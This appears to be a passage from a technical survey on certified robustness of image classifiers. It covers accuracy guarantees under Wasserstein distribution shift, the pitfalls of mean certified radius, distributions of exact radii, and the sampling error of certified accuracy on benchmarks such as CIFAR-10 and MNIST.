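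Being able to move some images further than others helps an attacker. Suppose half of the images have an exact L2 radius of 0.2 and the other half have an exact radius of 0.8. An attacker who can move every image by up to 0.5 can change the decision only for the first half. An attacker who can move images by 0.5 on average can move the first half by 0.2 and the second half by 0.8, which changes the decision for all of them.

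Ordinary certificates still give a lower bound on accuracy under such shifts. Suppose a network correctly classifies 60% of images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A shift that moves images by 0.1 on average can move at most 20% of them farther than 0.5, so accuracy stays at or above 40%.

Measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence work poorly here because they compare probabilities without accounting for the distance between inputs. If every photograph gets slightly darker, the old and new collections may have no image in common. The divergence is then infinite, however small the change, while the Wasserstein distance stays small.

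### A guarantee on accuracy under shift

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certify a classifier that adds random noise to each input before classifying it. Unlike the smoothed classifiers in the previous section, it uses a single noisy copy and takes no vote. If the data distribution shifts by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε, the classifier's expected accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and L2 distance between images,

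ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

where erf is the error function. We can derive the guarantee in three steps:

1. Moving one image by a distance d changes the probability of any event involving its noisy copy by at most ψ(d). This includes the event that the network classifies the copy correctly.
2. A transport plan pairs the original images with shifted ones at an average distance of at most ε. The accuracy therefore changes by at most the average of ψ(d) over these pairs.
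3. ψ is an increasing function that flattens as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 can reduce accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and a shift of 0.5 by at most 38. If accuracy on the nominal distribution is 80%, it stays above 72% under the smaller shift and above 41% under the larger one. The nominal accuracy is estimated from a finite sample, so Kumar and colleagues use a lower confidence bound for it. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, computing a certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds.

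The certificate requires no assumptions about the network. Earlier bounds required a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and this limit is extremely large for deep networks. But the guarantee covers only changes to the images. Images with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart, so the shifted distribution must contain every class in the same proportion as before. A collection with more cats and fewer dogs is not covered, even if each photograph is unchanged.

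Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by changes in colour, brightness and saturation, so a large colour change that alters nearly every pixel can count as a small shift. The choice of noise affects the bound here too. For one kind of colour shift on CIFAR-10, they smoothed by picking one colour channel at random and certified an accuracy of 87.1% for shifts of any size.

Their theorem for such transformations requires that applying two changes in succession has the same effect as applying their sum. Flows of brightness have this property, so in principle the theorem also covers collections of images that differ by such flows. If we add uniform noise of width a to each flow coordinate, an average shift of ε under the image distance W1 changes the accuracy by at most ε/a.

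### Estimates that are faster but not certain

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai and colleagues studied networks without added noise. They attacked networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. When an attack could change each pixel of every image by up to 8/255, the networks' average accuracy was 57.66%. When it could distribute a budget of the same size across images, their average accuracy fell to 45.46%.

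The second attack used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and so penalizes large movements more than W1 does. With a standard objective, the attack used part of its perturbation budget on images that were already misclassified, so the networks appeared to keep 79.00% accuracy. Bai and colleagues changed the objective so that the attack does not perturb these images.

They also estimate a lower bound on the share of accuracy that survives a shift of size δ:

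(W − V(δ)) / (W − V(0))

Here W is the average loss on misclassified images, V(0) is the average loss on all images, and V(δ) is the highest average loss that a shift of size δ can cause. If W is 3, V(0) is 0.6 and V(δ) is 0.9, the estimate is 2.1/2.4, so the network keeps at least 87.5% of its original accuracy. A linear approximation based on the gradients of the loss provides an estimate of V(δ). This took at most 1.5 seconds per 100 images, while AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, took between about three and 40 minutes.

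The approximation's error becomes negligible as δ approaches zero, but its size at any particular δ is unknown, so the estimate is not a certificate in the sense used so far. At pixel changes of 8/255, the supposed lower bound for some networks was false because it was higher than their accuracy under attack. The estimate also assumes that small shifts rarely change a decision, which is close to what a certificate would have to prove.

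Bai and colleagues proposed two training methods but left their evaluation to later work. The 2025 paper on Wasserstein distributional adversarial training covers this subject. Such training may make a network more robust, but guaranteeing robustness still requires a separate proof.

### When the distribution is only partly known

A probabilistic certificate for one distribution is of limited use if nobody knows the true distribution. The analyst can instead certify the network for a set of plausible distributions, but this gives a smaller radius or a higher bound on the violation probability.

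If the set of allowed distributions contains every distribution on a ball, the result is an ordinary certificate. A single failing input rules out any useful bound, because one of the distributions puts all its probability on that input. PROVEN has a version for independent noise within fixed limits, which allows many distributions but not all.

The linear classifier with 784 equal weights shows what each assumption is worth. Noise changes each pixel by at most ε, and one failure in 10,000 is acceptable:

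| Assumption about the noise | Largest ε, relative to the worst-case radius |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Average of zero | 1 |
| Average of zero, independent between pixels | 6.5 |
| Uniform, independent between pixels | 13 |

An average of zero doesn't help by itself, because the noise could follow the worst direction half the time and its opposite the other half. Most of the gain comes from independence. The value of 6.5 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent, bounded variables. No method could raise it above about 7.5, because noise that is always −ε or ε also meets the assumption. Not knowing the shape of the noise therefore lowers the certified value by a factor of about two in this example.

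Another option is to allow every distribution within a small Wasserstein distance of the assumed one. For g, we can compute the worst of these directly by taking the probability closest to ±1 and moving it just far enough to cause a failure. With a distance of 0.01, the violation probabilities increase as follows:

| Assumed noise between −1.25 and 1.25 | Assumed distribution exact | Worst distribution within 0.01 |
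|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 33% |
| Gaussian with σ = 0.5, cut off | 3.3% | 11% |
| Gaussian with σ = 0.25, cut off | 0.006% | 2.8% |

Errors in the assumed noise distribution raise the bound by the largest factor where the original bound was smallest. For the narrow Gaussian, an average error of 0.01 in the noise raises the bound by a factor of more than 400. Certifying a very small violation probability therefore depends on knowing the tails of the noise distribution accurately.

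The theorem by Kumar and colleagues also applies here if we treat the noisy copies of one input as the data distribution. If the classifier adds its own Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, its violation probability can differ by at most 0.8 percentage points between the assumed distribution and any distribution within 0.01 of it. But adding this noise changes the classifier and may increase its violation probability under the assumed distribution.

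The analyst also has to justify the size of the allowed distance. Bai and colleagues cite a general bound on the Wasserstein distance between a data distribution and a random sample of N images from it. The bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the bound for all 50,000 training images is only 0.4% smaller than for a single image. The true distance may shrink much faster because real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, but the general bound doesn't take this into account.

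## How certified radii vary with the inputs on which they are measured

Each certified radius applies to a single input, but papers compare averages over an evaluation set. Those averages depend on which inputs are in the set, because some inputs lie closer to a decision boundary than others, the verifier may be looser on some inputs, and a small set may by chance contain unusually easy or hard ones.

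### The certified accuracy curve

Researchers usually summarise certified radii with a curve that gives, for each radius r, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies beyond r. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and can only fall as r grows. Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), measured it for smoothed classifiers on 500 ImageNet images:

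| L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The two curves cross between 1.5 and 2, so which classifier is better depends on the radius. The first curve drops to zero in that range because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 votes is about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

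The area under the curve is the mean certified radius, if misclassified inputs count as zero. Many papers report this one number, but it hides the shape of the curve. Here are made-up radii for two networks on two evaluation sets of five images, all correctly classified:

| Set | Network | Certified radii | Mean | At least 0.04 | At least 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05 | 80% | 20% |
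| 1 | B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.12 | 0.05 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.05 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | B | 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.05 | 80% | 0% |

The mean is 0.05 in every row. At a radius of 0.04, network A is better on the first set and network B on the second. Within each set, the ranking also reverses between 0.04 and 0.07.

### Why the mean radius favours easy inputs

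*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a more specific problem with using the mean for randomized smoothing. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) rises steeply as the winning share p approaches one. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to the mean radius as raising another image's radius from 0 to 0.76.

One comparison uses two classifiers and a data set with two equally common classes. The first classifier always predicts the same class, so it is right on half of the images. The second is right on every image, with p = 0.9. With 50 votes per image, the mean radius is 0.565 for the constant classifier and 0.544 for the other. With 100 votes, the constant classifier has the smaller mean radius, 0.750 against 0.756. With 200 votes it has the larger one again, 0.913 against 0.909, and this remains true for any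 larger number of votes.

Sun, Mao and colleagues also found this bias in real training methods. On CIFAR-10, the methods with the highest mean radii had more images with p close to one than plain training with Gaussian noise did, but also more with p close to zero. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p instead. For a fixed noise level and number of votes, this distribution gives the same information as the certified accuracy curve and also shows how far the failed images are from being certified.

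The mean certified radius also depends on whether misclassified images are counted. In an MNIST comparison in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), a classifier trained with Gaussian noise has a mean radius of 1.094, and one also trained on adversarial examples has 1.081. But the second classifier certifies more images at every listed radius up to 1.75, for example 72.4% against 62.4% at a radius of 0.5. These percentages are consistent with the means only if the means leave out misclassified images. Counting those images as having a radius of zero gives means of about 0.84 and 0.96, which reverses the ranking.

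*RRISE* (2026) plots a separate curve for borderline inputs, with p between 0.5 and 0.75. Their radii are at most 0.67σ, so they add little to the mean radius, but a small error in estimating p can determine whether they get a certificate.

### The distribution of exact radii

For smoothed classifiers, these curves reflect both the robustness of the classifier and the looseness of the proof. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used complete verifiers to get close to the exact radii. Their main experiment covered 12 fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST with standard training. For each network, they used the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images.

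They measured L∞ distance and searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. To save time, they tested two radii at once. A proof of robustness at the larger radius also covers the smaller one, and an adversarial example at the smaller radius also rules out robustness at the larger one, so either result let them stop the other test. This reduced the average waiting time per training image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds compared with testing one radius at a time, but used more processor time in total.

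Each test had a one-hour time limit. For 61 of the 2,301 image-network pairs, a time-out or memory error left a gap between the largest certified radius and the smallest radius with a known adversarial example. For the rest, the certified radius is within one grid step of the exact radius.

The networks' robustness rankings on the training images depended strongly on the radius. At 0.012, a common choice in the literature, the network called net was robust on 100% of its correctly classified images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At 0.04, net was robust on 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%.

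For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve and the radii have a long tail of very robust images. But with only about 100 images, this result is weak evidence that the radii are log-normal. The test also rejects too rarely if it uses standard thresholds and the curve was fitted to the same radii. With 400 images, the test did reject the log-normal. Bosman and colleagues say this is because the test is too strict for large samples of discrete values, but a larger sample also reveals smaller real departures. The log-normal is probably best treated as a convenient approximation.

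### Training images, test images and other data sets

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and they conclude that the distribution on training images is enough to assess a network's robustness. Their table of means makes this conclusion less certain. The mean radius is lower on test images for ten networks and equal for the other two, and the average drop is about 7%, which is too small to detect in one network with 100 images. The consistent direction could reflect a real difference, or the 100 test images, which all the networks share, may be a little harder.

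An image that is robust for one network is often, but not always, robust for another, so no set of images is equally easy for every network. The average rank correlation between two networks' radii was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means that both networks rank the images in the same order. For individual pairs of networks, the correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.82.

The log-normal shape did not hold reliably for other networks. The test rejected it on test images for all four adversarially trained versions of two of the MNIST networks. For one network trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, only the adversarially trained versions passed the test.

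The radii for harder data sets were also much less precise. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier solved no query for 30% of the test images after ordinary training, and for 51% and 62% after two kinds of adversarial training. For convolutional MNIST networks, between 73% and 100% of images had an unresolved query between the certified radius and the nearest known adversarial example. Bosman and colleagues therefore draw no general conclusions about the distributions for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

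### Correct, misclassified and adversarial inputs

A network can be robust around an input that it misclassifies, but the radius is usually smaller. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, used this to flag suspicious inputs while a network is running. They computed L∞ radii for correctly classified images, misclassified images and the results of several attacks. The table gives average radii from an incomplete verifier, over ten images of each type:

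| Network | Correct | Misclassified | FGSM | C&W | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.0227 | 0.0056 | 0.0066 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0175 | 0.0064 | 0.0032 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

C&W and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that alters the decision, so their images lie just across the boundary and have very small radii. FGSM takes a single step of fixed size, here 0.05, so its images can lie farther past the boundary.

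On the convolutional MNIST network, rejecting every image with a certified radius below 0.01 removed 75% of misclassified images and at least 95% of the images from each attack, but only 3% of correctly classified images. The check worked less well on CIFAR-10, where FGSM images had almost the same radii as correctly classified ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the check could search for adversarial examples with large radii.

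These differences affect any average that mixes types of input. The CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 73.66%. Based on the averages in the table, its mean radius is 0.0017 over correctly classified images and about 0.0015 over all images. The mean over all images drops to about 0.0013 if misclassified images count as zero.

Certified accuracy is ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that get a certificate, so it can rise when either one rises. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained certifiable CIFAR-10 networks with extra images from an image generator. Certified accuracy rose from 64.39% to 69.05% for a network called LOT, nearly all of it from better classification, since the certified share of correct images only rose from 84% to 85%. For another network, SortNet,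 certified accuracy rose from 36.50% to 41.78% with almost no change in ordinary accuracy, because the certified share rose from 67% to 76%.

Like Bosman and colleagues, Liu and colleagues looked for a simple distribution to describe the radii, but they tested a normal one. They report that the radii of correctly classified images passed a normality test at the 5% level for 25 of 34 networks, but their table lists 12 p-values below 0.05, which would leave 22. The exact radii of the small fully connected network also failed the test. A normal distribution can't be exactly right because it allows negative radii.

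### Separating real differences from loose bounds

For each input, we can write

certified radius = exact radius × tightness

where tightness is a number between 0 and 1. An incomplete verifier gives only the product. If one image has a certified radius of 0.01 and another has 0.02, the second may be more robust, or the verifier may just be tighter on it.

A complete verifier gives the exact radius for each input, up to the tolerance of the search. Dividing the incomplete verifier's radius by the exact radius gives the tightness for that input. If the tightness is the same for every input, the incomplete verifier understates all the radii by the same factor and still ranks the inputs correctly, but if the tightness varies, the ranking can be wrong.

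Liu and colleagues compared an incomplete verifier with an exact one on a network with three hidden layers of 30 ReLUs. Excluding the images for which the incomplete verifier returned zero, its radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. It could therefore reverse the order of two images, giving a radius of 0.0088 to one whose exact radius is 0.020 and 0.010 to one whose exact radius is 0.010. With both verifiers, though, correctly classified images had much larger radii than the other types.

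The same method works for certified accuracy at a fixed radius. The complete verifier separates the images that the incomplete verifier fails to certify into those that have an adversarial example and those for which the incomplete verifier's bound was too loose. For this reason, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen recommend using complete verification to compare networks, but they note that no result on a test set guarantees robustness around unseen inputs.

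Complete verification is often too slow to compute exact radii. Liu and colleagues could not get them for their convolutional MNIST network even after several days. Leaving out the images that time out would bias the sample, since they are unlikely to be typical. It is better to keep them and report a range for the share of images that are robust, counting the unsolved images first as not robust and then as robust. For the CIFAR-10 network with 62% of images unsolved, this range would be at least 62 percentage points wide at small radii, which is too wide to be useful.

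### The sampling error of certified accuracy

Even exact radii describe only the images in the evaluation set. If the true certified accuracy is q and the n images are a random sample, the standard error of the measured value is

√(q(1 − q)/n)

For q = 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 images, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction. The standard error is 2.2 points with 500 images and 0.5 points with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It is smaller when q is near 0% or 100%; at q = 90%, for example, it is 3 points with 100 images.

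Comparing two networks on the same images can be more precise, because the difference depends only on the images that one network certifies and the other doesn't. Suppose network A certifies 60 of 100 images and network B certifies 55. If A certifies every image that B does and five more, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. If A certifies 25 images that B doesn't and B certifies 20 that A doesn't, the standard error is 6.7 points, and A's five-point lead could easily be due to chance. Papers rarely give these counts, and without them we can't tell whether the lead of 29% to 26% in the ImageNet table is due to chance.

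The reversal between net and relu_4_1024 is more convincing. The 17-point difference at a radius of 0.04 has a standard error of about 7 points if we treat the two samples as independent. But Bosman and colleagues chose this example from many pairs of networks and radii, which makes a large difference more likely to appear by chance.

Both studies also checked whether their images were representative. Liu and colleagues repeated their rejection test with 100 random images of each type. At the threshold of 0.01, it rejected 4% of correctly classified images (3% in the original test) and 80% of misclassified ones (75% in the original). Bosman and colleagues compared 100 training images with 400 others on five networks. The largest difference in mean radius was 0.005 (0.072 versus 0.067), only slightly more than one standard error.

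Wegel and colleagues found similar distributions of certified radii across six reference distributions. This similarity doesn't show that every run used the same images, because sampling error would typically make two random sets of 100 images differ by only about 5 to 10 points in the middle of the curve.

A larger evaluation set doesn't remove the variation from training. Altstidl and colleagues found that a different random seed or a small change in the training settings can raise certified accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point, which is as large as the sampling error on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

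### Corrupted and shifted images

The standard error estimates how much certified accuracy would vary between samples of images from the same source. On images from a different source, certified accuracy can change by much more. The certificates remain valid, but the radii may be smaller and more decisions may be wrong.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Pixel noise and similar fine-grained corruptions had the least effect on the mean certified radius. Fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, which alter large areas smoothly, reduced it by up to 54% at the highest severity. A likely reason for the difference is that the networks were trained on fine-grained noise.

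Sun, Mehra and colleagues report that networks trained for robustness without certificates stayed accurate on these corrupted images under attack, so the corruptions do not simply make the images unrecognisable. Training on images with a wider range of artificial distortions also improved certified radii on the CIFAR-10 benchmarks by 18.3% on average over other methods. But a mean radius doesn't show how the loss is distributed, since a 50% drop could mean that every radius halved or that half of the images lost their certificates entirely.

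Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on the certified networks of 2025 or 2026. The covariate shift in the title of the 2025 smoothing paper above comes from the denoiser, not from corrupted test images. The guarantees for shifted distributions in the previous section don't replace such a test, because they cover only shifts up to a stated size.

Another approach includes the shift in the certified set. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark that places an image generator in front of an MNIST classifier. The generator takes an image and a few numbers that control how it is slanted, and the verifier must prove that the classifier is correct for every setting within a given range. This certifies many slanted versions of one image, whereas the tests on CIFAR-10-C certify a ball around one corrupted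 image. The proof covers only the distortions the generator can produce, which may differ from those in real photographs.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for this kind of certificate on the first 100 images that the classifier got right. For shearing, the verifier certified 76 images with a range of 0.1 but only four with a range of 0.2. Sampling error can't explain such a large drop, but looseness and time-outs might explain part of it, since the verifier had only 20 minutes per image. To find out how many of the other 72 images really stopped being robust, we would need the number for which the verifier found a sheared version that the classifier gets wrong.
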